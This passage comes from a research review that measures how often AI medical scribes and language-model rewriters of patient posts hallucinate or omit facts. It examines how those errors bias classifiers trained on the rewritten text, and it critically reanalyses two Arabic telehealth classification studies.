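Two of the scribes recorded what patients said on the telephone as physical examination findings. This happened in ten consultations. In one, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient but cannot, yet the note describes the rash under the physical examination heading. A later reader would think a doctor had seen what the patient only described.

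One error fits none of the categories that Fox and colleagues took from earlier studies. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the splint as applied. This happened in a single consultation, so its frequency is unknown. It would be hard to catch by searching the transcript for the words in the note, because the clinician said them. People also correct themselves in writing ("I take metformin, sorry, I stopped that in May"), and a rewriter could make the same mistake.

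The 31.3% rate partly reflects how the test was designed. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate also ranged from 43.4% on the British recordings to 13.5% on a set of consultations that one of the researchers wrote, so a different mix of material would have given a different total. The scribe that received a written transcript instead of sound had errors in 21.3% of its notes, about half the rate of the other two. Its task was the closest of the three to rewriting a patient's post, but it was also a different product, so its lower rate may be due to the product rather than the written input.

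Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. They used none of its products in the study and have released their prompts and findings. Still, the company benefits if buyers conclude that scribes need checking.

### How strict was the reviewer?

The same team then measured how much their own strictness had affected the result. They had Claude Opus 5 review again the 1,295 possible errors proposed for 115 of the notes, keeping the model, transcripts and settings the same and changing only the instruction. The model was now to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

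| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient towards the finding | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on one paragraph of instructions to the reviewing model. The choice of model also matters. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker made almost no difference to the total.

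Fox and colleagues decline to call either standard correct, but the strict one may miss many real errors. Two doctors, one of them outside the team, reviewed samples without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 32 of the 33 findings that the models had kept. But they also judged as real errors all 13 candidates in the samples that the models had rated important and then rejected. The doctors may have been inclined to agree with anything they were shown, since between them they rejected only one of the 46 items.

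Augnito found a similar effect earlier in 2026. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a language model checked notes from 100 consultations and found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2% when it had to flag every claim not explicitly stated. When it could accept reasonable medical inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found. The company concludes that the strict count mostly reflects a fault in the evaluation. The close match is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the model and the human reviewers could have flagged different claims. The second check also had access to a database of medical terms, so the instruction was not the only change.

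Neither of Augnito's figures quite fits rewrites that go to a disease classifier. The lenient check accepts inferred diagnoses, while the strict one also counts harmless rewording as errors, such as "post-prandial pain" for pain after meals.

Published counts also differ because studies define hallucination differently. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (Das, Ahmed and Sakib, 2025) lists leaving out key details as one of four types of hallucination, so a summary that invents nothing can still contain one. Williams and colleagues used a narrower definition and counted a wrong statement as an inaccuracy, not a hallucination, if the correct version appeared in the source. The wrong-side errors in the stroke summaries would therefore count as hallucinations under the Berlin study's definition but as inaccuracies under the San Francisco study's.

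### Why omissions are the hardest to count

Published counts differ most on omissions. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in the scribe census, but between 54% and 86% in three earlier studies of AI-written notes that Fox and colleagues cite. The scribes may have improved, but the method explains much of the difference. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The strict models upheld 32% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements, 25% of the proposed fabrications and 6% of the proposed omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, they had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. When Fox and colleagues instead counted the share of notes with an omission, they got 15%, close to the 18% in a study where doctors reviewed their own AI-drafted notes.

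How reviewers look for omissions also matters. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that searches a patient's hospital record for facts missing from a summary of the stay and ranks them. Two doctors reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries written by a language model. They agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 (96%), compared with 47% in the emergency department study. Hospital stays are longer and more complicated than emergency visits, but I suspect that much of the difference arises because recognising a missing fact on a list is easier than noticing its absence unaided. The doctors also differed in what they considered meaningful. Of the 250 suggestions, 141 were accepted by at least one doctor but only 71 by both.

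Omission rates also depend on the type of source text. For *CARE* (2026), a method for adding missing content back to medical summaries, two clinicians marked important source sentences that the summary did not cover. In simulated conversations between doctors and patients, they marked 27 and 31 of 826 sentences, or 3% to 4%, close to the 3.45% that Asgari and colleagues found. In hospital records, they marked 264 and 259 of 1,808, or about 14%. Conversation contains a lot of filler, so a summary can leave out most of it without losing anything. A forum post of four or five sentences is denser. The summary of the post about the 65-year-old mother left out six of the post's eleven facts. One post is too few to estimate a rate, but 3% is unlikely to apply to text like that.

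### Errors in lists of symptoms, and the few counts on patients' own text

For entity extraction, researchers usually count how many items in the text the model found and how many it marked wrongly. Nghiem, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Patient History from Clinical Text*, counted both for 61 outpatient notes in which annotators had marked 1,449 details of the patients' histories. GPT-4o, which had no training examples, missed 47.6% of these details and marked 1,498 passages that the annotators had not. Clinicians wrote the notes, so these results are only indirect evidence about patients' posts.

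Smaller models trained on such notes did better overall but struggled with symptoms. GatorTron, one of the two best, missed 109 of the 268 symptoms that accompanied a patient's main complaint (41%), filed another 26 under the wrong heading and marked 132 passages it should have left unmarked. In total, it made almost as many errors as there were symptoms, while its errors on family history equalled only 18% of the number of items. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that many of these details are hard to find because people describe them in everyday words and one category can cover very different things.

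These figures make extraction look worse than it would be in a simple pipeline that gives a classifier a plain list of symptoms. The model had to distinguish a patient's main complaint from accompanying symptoms and past illnesses, so a headache under the wrong heading counted as an error, even though it would still appear in a plain list. The wrongly marked passages were not invented either, since the words are in the note. The 41% is harder to discount, because those symptoms would be missing from any list.

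Very few counts concern text that patients wrote themselves. The most useful recent one comes from *AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to extract side effects of weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic from Reddit posts and reviews on the consumer health website WebMD. The model had to ignore symptoms that people only feared or said they did not have. The team checked the results on 300 posts. On Reddit, 88% of the side effects the model extracted were correct, and it found 78% of those the annotators had marked. On WebMD, where each review is about a named drug, the figures were 91% and 87%.

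Working from patients' own words on Reddit, a current model still missed more than one in five side effects, and about one in eight of those it reported was wrong. The wrong ones are more likely to be misreadings than inventions, because the system required the model to cite the sentence behind each side effect and checked that the wording appeared there. The model may, for example, have mistaken a symptom of the illness for an effect of the drug.

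The same system lost more before extraction, when another model selected posts that described someone's actual experience with a drug. In a test on 200 posts, that model found only 69% of the relevant ones. The extraction figures don't include this loss. If the losses at the two steps are independent, about 54% of the side effects in relevant Reddit posts would reach the final database.

Xue and colleagues studied drug safety rather than diagnosis, and their model made lists instead of rewriting posts. There is even less evidence on refining or summarising patients' complaints. Zhang and colleagues found a 47% error rate in 2023, but patients' questions made up only a third of their sample, and the models are long out of date. Counts for portal messages or the forms patients fill in before an appointment are even harder to find. Anyone who needs a hallucination or omission rate for a pipeline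 that rewrites such text will almost certainly have to measure it on their own data.

### Do clinicians make fewer errors?

Clinicians also leave things out and make mistakes, so a model's error rate is hard to interpret without the rate for clinicians doing the same task. In the British study of simulated primary-care records, reviewers found 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. They rated the doctors' summaries slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00.

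This is decent but not strong evidence that the two were similar. Shemtob and colleagues took the 11 and the 12 from cases where reviewers had identified a mistake, and did not check each summary fact by fact, so both numbers are probably too low. The seven doctors who wrote the records, all co-authors, also wrote the human summaries and rated other people's. They were not supposed to know which summaries came from GPT-4, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time.

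Other comparisons favour the clinicians. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the model's 4.52, with a similar gap for patient safety. The difference in completeness was smaller, 4.16 against 4.00. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that AI summaries added unsupported information more often than human ones. In an evaluation that Fox and colleagues cite, one scribe vendor reported hallucinations in 31% of its own notes and in 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. The 20% figure presumably overstates how often doctors made things up. They may have written down something they saw or already knew, which a reviewer with only the recording would count as unsupported.

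Asgari and colleagues claim that their best prompts brought errors below the human level, but the comparison is uneven. For people, they use an earlier finding of about one error and four omissions per note. For GPT-4, they cite only major errors. In one of their two best experiments, 25 notes had ten major omissions, or 0.4 per note, but they also had 74 minor ones. Counting both gives 3.4 per note, not far below the human figure of four. The other experiment had no major omissions and 54 minor ones, or about 2.2 per note. The human figure also comes from a different study with different reviewers, and the scribe census shows how much that alone can change a count.

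Comparing models with clinicians makes sense for scribes and discharge summaries, because somebody has to write those documents. It makes much less sense when a model rewrites a patient's post for a classifier, because no doctor would otherwise have summarised it. The classifier could instead be given the original post, which contains no rewriting errors, so a rewriter as accurate as a doctor could still make the classifier perform worse.

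## How does an error in the rewritten text reach a classifier trained on it?

A classifier learns which features of a text go with each label. If posts labelled "severe" often mention breathlessness, it learns to treat breathlessness as a sign of severity. If a language model has rewritten the posts before training, the classifier learns to link the labels to the rewritten text, including any omissions or additions.

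### Rewriting cannot add information about the patient

Call the source text X, the correct label Y and the rewritten text T(X). Information theory describes how much one thing reveals about another as their *mutual information*, written I. So I(Y; X) is the amount by which reading the post reduces uncertainty about the label. If the rewriter sees only the post, then

I(Y; T(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

The rewritten text cannot contain more information about the correct label than the original post did. This rule, the data processing inequality, holds however capable the rewriter is, and even if its output varies from run to run. It also holds when the rewriter has medical knowledge, which can help interpret what a patient wrote but is the same for every patient, so it adds no new observation of this one. The rule would stop applying only if the rewriter received something besides the post, such as the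 patient's record or, through a careless prompt, the diagnosis column of the training data.

In *COSMIC*, Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) applied the inequality to summaries. They pointed out that a summariser without information about the later task may drop what that task needs. They also proved that the mutual information between source texts and summaries sets upper and lower limits on the error rate of the best possible classifier, whatever the task. These limits are loose, and a summary can preserve nearly everything in a post but still lose the one fact that a particular classifier depends on.

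Augmentation avoids the loss in principle, because the source text and its rewrite together contain exactly as much information about the label as the source alone.

### Why accuracy can still rise

The inequality describes an ideal reader who can use everything in a text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain one, although a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decryption therefore creates "usable information" without adding any information in the stricter sense.

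A rewriter can add background knowledge that a small classifier is unlikely to learn from its training data. If the name Concor appears only twice in the training posts, the classifier has little chance of learning what it implies. Adding that Concor is a beta-blocker lets the classifier connect the post with other posts about heart drugs.

Cleaner text also helps when examples are scarce. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a classifier that estimates the average of each of two classes from examples and assigns each new case to the class with the nearer average. Their data were points with many noisy coordinates, and their processing step reduced the number of coordinates without moving the two averages closer together. They proved that this step lowers the error rate for any finite training set with equal numbers of examples from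 each class. In one setting, which cuts 2,000 coordinates to 1,000, their formula gives an error rate of 26% before processing and 20% after it with 100 examples per class. With 10,000 examples per class, the rates are 7.1% and 6.9%.

The proof applies only when the processing step keeps everything that separates the classes, and a rewriter that deletes a patient's age or laxative may not do that. Turgeman and Tirer's practical experiments also used images, not text. But their result explains how rewriting can lose information and still raise accuracy. It also suggests that the benefit shrinks as labelled examples accumulate, while the deleted facts remain missing, so an improvement seen with a few hundred posts may disappear with fifty thousand.

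### A symptom that the rewriter drops or invents

A made-up example shows how omissions and hallucinations change the evidence in a set of posts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts describe severe illness and 800 describe mild illness, and 60% of the severe posts and 10% of the mild ones mention a certain symptom. A mention is then six times as common in severe posts as in mild ones, so its *likelihood ratio* is 6. The absence of a mention has a likelihood ratio of 0.44 (40% divided by 90%), so it points towards mild illness.

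| Text the classifier sees | Severe posts with the symptom | Mild posts with the symptom | Likelihood ratio if present | Likelihood ratio if absent | Share severe if present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 120 | 80 | 6 | 0.44 | 60% |
| Rewriter drops the symptom from 30% of posts that state it | 84 | 56 | 6 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Same omissions, and rewriter inserts it into 5% of posts that lack it | 88 | 92 | 3.8 | 0.63 | 49% |
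| Rewriter drops it from 50% of severe posts and 10% of mild posts that state it, and inserts nothing | 60 | 72 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 45% |

If the rewriter drops the symptom equally often from both kinds of post, a mention of it is as informative as before. The absence of a mention becomes less informative, because some of the posts without the symptom now come from patients who reported it.

Insertions do the opposite and make a mention less meaningful. At a 5% insertion rate, the rewriter adds the symptom to 36 of the 720 mild posts that lack it, while only 56 mild posts still contain a genuine mention. A given insertion rate does more damage when the symptom is rarer among mild cases.

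In the last row, the rewriter invents nothing, but a mention still loses almost half its value because the omissions are mainly in the severe posts.

### Random errors and errors that depend on the class

A rewriter that is not given the label can still make more errors in one class than in another, because the text of severe and mild posts differs. For example, people with serious illnesses may write longer posts with more symptoms, and a tight word limit would then remove more of what they wrote.

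The best-measured case comes from job advertisements. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a seven-billion-parameter language model to mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn postings offered remote work, then estimated how much more remote jobs paid. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than the ones it caught among otherwise similar postings. It tended to detect remote work mentioned at the top of a short posting and miss a single mention in a long one, and longer postings were for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. When Farahat chose the same number of misses at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared.

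More data would not have helped, because the model would have kept missing the same kind of job. The usual check is to read the postings that the model marked as remote and count how many really are. That would not have helped either, because almost all of them were. Similarly, checking whether the patient mentioned each symptom in a rewritten post can find insertions but not omissions.

This result comes from only one dataset and concerns an estimated pay gap, not a classifier's accuracy. But a symptom that a patient mentions once in the middle of a long history seems about as easy to miss as a remark about remote work in a long job advertisement.

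Other research also suggests that language models' errors are often not random. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) covers 37 tasks in which models labelled texts for later statistical analysis. Even when the analysis correctly detected an effect, its estimated size was off by an average of 41% to 77%, depending on the model. In 4% to 16% of cases, the estimated effect was in the wrong direction.

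There is some medical evidence too, although it comes from hospital records. In *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models*, Cardamone, Olfson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to sort 846 mental health terms into 42 categories that a prediction model could use. GPT-4 put all 16 terms about eating disorders in the right category, but only three of the 12 about suicidal behaviour. It also filed 18 of the 36 bipolar terms under mood symptoms, and "cutting" under injury instead of self-harm. The team didn't train a prediction model on these categories, but a model predicting suicide risk from them would have lost much of its most relevant evidence, while one predicting eating disorders would have lost none.

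Class-dependent errors can even make a classifier look better. If the rewriter in the example above dropped the symptom from 10% of the severe posts that mention it and 50% of the mild ones, the likelihood ratio of a mention would rise from 6 to 10.8. This would not break the information limit, because the rewriter would be using the rest of each post to keep or drop the mention, which would add its estimate of severity to the text.

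### When the rewriter writes down its own guess

A rewriter can also pass on its judgement explicitly, by naming a disease or severity that the source text does not state. For example, GPT-3 attributed one patient's sores to staphylococcus.

*Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* (Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened in a more modern system. GPT-5 summarised clinicians' notes about lymphedema, a chronic swelling of the limbs, then combined the summaries into one history per patient and extracted items such as treatments and disease stage. The team reviewed 100 notes, of which only 13 stated the stage. In nine of the 100 summaries, GPT-5 added a stage that the note did not state, apparently inferring it from the examination findings, and the reviewers judged all nine correct. It also correctly added a stage to seven of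 50 patient histories. In the final step, where it could answer that it was unsure, it supplied 11 stages that its input did not state, and three were wrong.

Fisher and colleagues found the additions useful because so few notes gave the stage, which is reasonable for research that needs the stage itself. But a severity classifier trained on these summaries would learn from GPT-5's estimates of severity as if clinicians had recorded them.

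Training pushes such a classifier to copy the guess if copying is more accurate than working from the symptoms. Suppose that the rewriter's guesses are right for 80% of posts, and that a small classifier using only the symptoms would be right for 75%. Copying raises accuracy to about 80%, but the rewriter now does most of the diagnosing, and the classifier repeats the rewriter's mistakes. A doctor who reads the summary and then sees a matching label may mistake the label for an independent second opinion. Augmentation doesn't prevent the copying, because the guess is still in the input. A developer who wants the language model's diagnosis would do better to ask for it directly and measure how often it is right.

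### Labels that come from the rewritten text

So far the labels have been correct and only the text has changed. If annotators read the rewritten text, the rewriter's errors can enter the labels too. Two of the three versions of the gym-goer's post omit "sometimes", and an annotator who saw only one of those might rate his weakness as more serious than he described. The classifier would then learn from a misleading text and a label that agrees with it.

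The information limit is reversed when an annotator assigns the label Y′ after reading only the rewrite, T(X). Then I(Y′; X) ≤ I(Y′; T(X)), so the original post, X, can never predict the label better than the rewrite does. A comparison between the two would favour rewriting even if every rewrite were wrong.

It's unclear whether this affected the two Arabic telehealth studies. Mohamed and colleagues list annotation as a step after the rewriting, and Hamdi and colleagues write that each paired dataset "is then annotated". But both papers also mention the label categories when describing how the posts were collected, so the posts may well have been labelled before they were rewritten. Neither paper specifies which text the annotators read. If they saw the original post next to the rewrite, as the word "paired" suggests, they could have corrected for some of the rewrite's errors.

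### When training and use do not match

A classifier trained on rewritten posts may later receive raw ones, perhaps because a clinic doesn't want to pay for a language model to process each message or send patients' words to another company. The raw writing is unfamiliar to the classifier, as the rambling narratives were to BERT in the experiment by Mama and colleagues. A symptom also predicts severity more or less strongly in the raw posts than in the rewritten ones. A classifier trained on the text in the last row of the table has learned that 45% of posts with the symptom are severe, but in the raw posts 60% are, so it underestimates the risk for everyone who reports the symptom.

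Replacing the rewriter with a newer version has a similar effect. Suppose the old version dropped the symptom from 30% of the posts that stated it but never invented it, and the new one also inserts it into 5% of the posts that lack it. The classifier still assigns a 60% chance of severe illness when the symptom is mentioned, although the true figure has fallen to 49%. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), which examines how often leading models disagree with one another, describes the choice of a model as an implicit choice of "a particular error profile". A model that is better on average can therefore still worsen the predictions of a classifier fitted to the old model's errors.

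*LLM-based annotation and token-augmented modeling for emotional tone classification* used a language model to label posts from online cancer support groups and to add each writer's role and type of cancer to the classifier's input. The model's labels showed a shift in severity, and the researchers could not tell whether the model or the wording of its instructions had caused it. They also had not checked the added details by hand.

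Augmentation can also lose text, because the software usually cuts off the end when a post and its rewrite together exceed the classifier's length limit. Most forum posts and their rewrites fit within BERT's 512 tokens, but developers often set a lower limit, such as 128, to save memory. The classifier loses part of the rewrite if the post comes first, and the end of the post if the rewrite comes first. The end of the post may be the only place that still contains a fact the rewriter dropped. The longest posts lose the most, so this error can also depend on the class. Neither Arabic study reports its limit.

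### Why a good test score can hide all this

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on posts it has not seen before. If the same rewriter prepared those posts, they contain the same kinds of error as the training posts, and the classifier has already adapted to those errors. The score then measures how well the classifier predicts the label from rewritten text, but not how much better it might have done with the original. If the labels also came from rewritten text, the score partly measures agreement with the rewriter. Mohamed and colleagues included a comparison with the original posts alone, but when they tested models on augmented posts, the test posts also contained Llama 3's output.

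Overall accuracy can also hide a large change for the patients who matter most. For example, a classifier that labels a post severe if it states the symptom in the table, and not severe otherwise, gets 840 of 1,000 source posts right. After the rewriter drops the symptom from 30% of the posts that state it, the classifier gets 828 right. This fall in accuracy, from 84% to 82.8%, would be too small to distinguish from chance variation on a test set of a few hundred posts. But the number of severe cases the classifier finds falls from 120 to 84.

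With the insertions added, fewer than half of the posts that mention the symptom are severe, so the most accurate rule is to call every post mild. That rule is right 80% of the time but finds no severe cases. Real classifiers use many symptoms and would rarely fail so completely. Reporting accuracy separately for each class makes missed cases easier to see.

### How large are the effects in practice?

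Direct measurements are scarce, and most concern facts that a model extracted from clinicians' notes for use in statistics. Several are reassuring. The review *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* (Ge, Sun and Wang, 2026) describes a study in which a model extracted the results of surgery with 95.65% accuracy. Using its output instead of a hand-built database changed the estimated cost-effectiveness of surgery by only 2.08%, although the comparison covered just 69 operations. In another study cited in the review, models read simulated notes from a drug trial, and the estimated benefit of the drug differed by 1% from the estimate based on human review.

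*Dementia-R1* (2026) describes a harsher test, on a model trained in two stages to predict dementia. The first stage used clinical measurements that another language model had extracted from notes, and the researchers deliberately corrupted these measurements for up to 70% of a 1,000-patient sample. The final model's ability to rank patients by risk stayed within half a percentage point of its original 79.5%, where 50% is chance. This shows that some pipelines tolerate a great deal of error, but the errors were in the targets of an early training stage, not in the text from which the model made its predictions.

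The kind of error seems to matter more than the amount. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* describes a stress test on 40 synthetic letters about cancer patients. Spelling mistakes did not affect how accurately the model extracted data, but contradictions and especially missing facts substantially reduced its performance. If this also holds for patients' posts, refining them for a large model corrects spelling mistakes that it can already handle and risks introducing contradictions or omissions that it handles poorly. Small classifiers may cope less well with spelling mistakes, so they could still benefit from refinement.

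Simulations give more worrying figures. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, studied the Cox model, a standard method for relating patients' characteristics to the time until an event such as death. In one simulation, 1,500 patients had four characteristics with realistic-looking extraction errors. The estimated effects of the two yes-or-no characteristics, extracted with 76% and 84% accuracy, were about 50% and 35% too small. The estimated effect of one numerical characteristic was 19% too small, while that of the other was almost unaffected. Sondhi also showed that two extraction systems with identical precision and recall can produce different amounts of bias, so a vendor's published accuracy is not enough to predict the bias.

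### Correcting the estimates with a hand-checked sample

Statisticians can remove much of this bias if somebody checks a sample by hand. With one characteristic, they divide the uncorrected effect by the average rise in the true value for each rise of 1 in the extracted value, as measured in the checked sample. If that average is 0.8 and the uncorrected effect is 0.48, the corrected effect is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. With several characteristics, a matrix B replaces the 0.8, and the corrected effects are (Bᵀ)⁻¹β*, where β* is the vector of uncorrected effects. In Sondhi's simulation, which had both true and extracted values for 300 further patients, this correction reduced the bias to less than 0.03 for all four characteristics, whose true effects ranged in size from 0.35 to 0.60.

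The method assumes that, among patients with the same true characteristics, the errors are unrelated to the outcome. A rewriter may well violate this assumption, because the post it reads also reveals how ill the patient is.

Prediction-powered inference, one of two related methods outlined in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), can avoid the assumption by measuring the errors directly. Suppose that the rewritten versions of 5,000 severe posts mention a symptom 45% of the time. A clinician then reads the originals of a random 300 of these posts and finds the symptom in 61% of them, although only 46% of their rewrites mention it. Adding this 15-point difference to the 45% gives a corrected estimate of 60% for all 5,000 posts. Doing the same for mild posts gives a corrected likelihood ratio. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that checking 5% to 10% of the texts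 is typically enough for corrections of this kind. Researchers almost never correct for such errors, according to *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods*.

The choice of sample matters as much as its size. Farahat recommends checking records in which the model found nothing, where omissions are hidden, as well as those in which it found something. The checker should not know the outcome. In Farahat's study, a person's decisions about remote work followed pay about three times as steeply when they could see the salary as when they could not, although the difference was not conclusive. For patients' posts, this means hiding the severity label from whoever looks for missing symptoms.

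These corrections fix estimates about groups of patients. They can show that a rewriter drops a quarter of the mentions of a symptom, but not which future patients' mentions it will drop. Group estimates may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which symptoms accompany severe illness. But a classifier that sorts incoming complaints has to label each patient separately, and adjusting the averages doesn't restore a symptom that the rewriter deleted from a patient's text.

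## Did classifiers trained on rewritten patients' posts do better or worse?

Some classifiers did better and some did worse, mostly by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. The most direct evidence comes from the two Arabic telehealth studies, which compared classifiers trained with and without Llama 3's refined texts, summaries and entity lists. Both studies used the same collection of patients' posts from an online health platform, labelled under a medical advisor's supervision.

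### Nine gains and eight losses

In February 2025, Mohamed and colleagues reported training three Arabic versions of BERT (CAMeL-BERT, AraBERT and Asafaya-BERT) to predict the type of disease and its severity. Each model used either a patient's post alone or the post plus one of Llama 3's outputs. The team trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

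| Input | CAMeL-BERT: type | CAMeL-BERT: severity | AraBERT: type | AraBERT: severity | Asafaya-BERT: type | Asafaya-BERT: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 79% | 63% | 65% | 65% | 73% | 65% |
| Post + refined text | 81% | 61% | 62% | 57% | 76% | 66% |
| Post + summary | 79% | 64% | 63% | 61% | 75% | 64% |
| Post + entity list | 83% | 69% | 62% | 64% | 75% | 66% |

Accuracy rose in nine of the 18 comparisons with the post alone, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. The largest gains, which the abstract highlights, were for CAMeL-BERT with entity lists, at four points on type and six on severity. AraBERT's accuracy fell every time, and its eight-point fall on severity with refined text was the largest change in either direction. On average across the three models, entity lists raised accuracy by one point on type and two on severity. Refined text raised it by less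 than a point on type and lowered it by three on severity. Summaries made no difference on type and lowered accuracy by about one point on severity.

Mohamed and colleagues describe the results more favourably. They write that CAMeL-BERT's severity accuracy stayed the same with rewritten text, although it fell from 63% to 61%. They also stress that models with both rewriting and training did much better than models with neither, but training explains nearly all of that difference. Without training, the models identified the type correctly only 13% to 20% of the time, whether or not the text had been rewritten, compared with about 14% for guessing among seven types.

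### The September study

Hamdi and colleagues dropped severity and predicted only which of seven types a complaint belonged to, such as internal medicine or orthopaedics. They also combined classifiers' predictions by majority vote.

| Version of the post | CAMeL-BERT | AraBERT | Asafaya-BERT | Vote of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.53% | 71.79% | 74.92% | 75.24% |
| Refined | 75.55% | 72.41% | 75.24% | 77.12% |
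| Summarised | 64.89% | 65.94% | 74.92% | 63.64% |
| Entity list | 74.61% | 68.97% | 73.67% | 75.24% |

Refined text now improved the scores of all three models, while summaries greatly lowered the scores of two. But the top row is a reason for caution, because scores on the original posts also changed between the papers. CAMeL-BERT fell from 79% in February to 70.53% in September, while AraBERT rose from 65% to 71.79%. Llama 3 hadn't rewritten these posts, yet the changes were larger than any single model's gain from rewriting in either paper. The team had changed how it trained the models and may have divided the posts differently. Choices unrelated to rewriting can therefore shift the results by seven or eight points.

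### How much of this is chance?

Neither paper gives the number of test posts, but the September scores imply that there were 319. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of posts, so with 319 posts every score must be a multiple of 1/319. Fifteen of the 16 scores in the table fit, including CAMeL-BERT's 70.53% (225/319) and 75.55% (241/319). The exception is AraBERT's 65.94%, which may be a typo for 65.83% (210/319). A random percentage with two decimals would fit only about one time in 31, so 15 matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

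For a classifier that is right about 75% of the time, the 95% margin of error on 319 posts is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 319) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

Most of the differences between individual models are smaller than that. When trained on refined text, CAMeL-BERT classified 16 more posts correctly, AraBERT two more and Asafaya-BERT one more. When trained on entity lists, CAMeL-BERT classified 13 more correctly, but AraBERT classified nine fewer and Asafaya-BERT four fewer.

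This margin is a little crude because the classifiers were tested on the same posts, so statistical significance depends on how many posts only one of them classified correctly. CAMeL-BERT's gain of 16 posts would be significant if there were fewer than about 67 such posts, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. The gain was also the best result of nine comparisons, and one good result in nine is not surprising.

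The poor result for summaries is much harder to dismiss as chance. The combined vote of the three models trained on summarised posts was right on 203 posts, against 240 for the three trained on the originals, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. Even if the two groups never got the same post wrong, which is the worst case for this comparison, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred tries.

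It is less clear that missing facts caused the gap. Asafaya-BERT got 239 posts right with the originals and the same number with the summaries. If the summaries had lost the facts needed to recognise the disease, it should have done worse too. The other two models may have handled such terse text poorly, or their training may have gone badly. A different random starting point alone can shift the scores of small models trained on limited data by several points, and the researchers report only one run of each. The vote scored lower than any of its three members, which suggests that the two weaker models often made the same mistake and outvoted the stronger one.

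There is also some doubt about whether these classifiers received the original posts. Hamdi and colleagues write that they paired every rewrite with its original post, but they label the results only "Summarized". In the February study, which clearly used pairs, summaries never changed type accuracy by more than two points. The bigger drop in September would be easier to explain if the classifiers received only the summaries. If they also received the original posts, no fact was missing from the input, unless the software cut off the end of it.

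### The best result, and the case for rewriting

The September paper's best score, 80.56%, came from a vote among some of its twelve classifiers. Twelve classifiers can form 4,083 groups of two or more, and the paper describes no separate set of posts for choosing among them. The researchers therefore seem to have used the test posts to choose the group, which would inflate the score.

A vote of all twelve classifiers, with no selection of which to include, reached 79.94%. That is 15 more posts classified correctly than with the three classifiers trained on the originals, and it is probably the best evidence in either paper that rewriting can help. Classifiers given different versions of a post make different mistakes, and voting cancels some of them out. But a vote of twelve would often beat a vote of three anyway. A fairer test would use a vote of twelve classifiers trained on the original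 posts, each from a different random start.

The researchers' case for cleaner text is sensible when labelled examples are scarce, and their results for refinement give it some support. Refined text improved type accuracy in five of the six comparisons across the two papers, but the papers share their posts, so their results are not independent. For summaries, however, Hamdi and colleagues conclude that "excessive compression of medical content may hinder classification performance".

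Neither team checked the rewrites for faithfulness, so nobody knows how many symptoms Llama 3 dropped or invented. A classifier's gain could come from a diagnosis that Llama 3 added, or from labels that annotators based on the rewritten text. The papers also don't give accuracy for each class, so readers can't tell which patients were classified less accurately after rewriting.

*Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, which shares an author with both studies, cites them for its claim that rewriting improves accuracy, but mentions neither AraBERT's drops in performance nor the poor result for summaries. The two studies support a much weaker claim, that adding refined text or entity lists to the original post may help some models by a few points.

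### When the wording is itself a symptom

Comparable tests on patient-portal messages are hard to find. The closest experiments concern dementia and mental health, and the best controlled of them used transcribed speech. In *Beyond surface form*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) studied people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers. In English, 156 people described a picture. In Brazilian Portuguese, 139 people, 23 of them with Alzheimer's, told a story from seven scenes.

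The team translated the Portuguese transcripts into English. A language model then replaced each transcript with a summary of one of three lengths or with a storyboard, a list of the main scenes. The team trained BERT on each version ten times. Their main measure was macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives the two groups equal weight. A perfect classifier scores 1.

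| Text | English: macro-F1 | English: Alzheimer's cases found | Portuguese: macro-F1 | Portuguese: Alzheimer's cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
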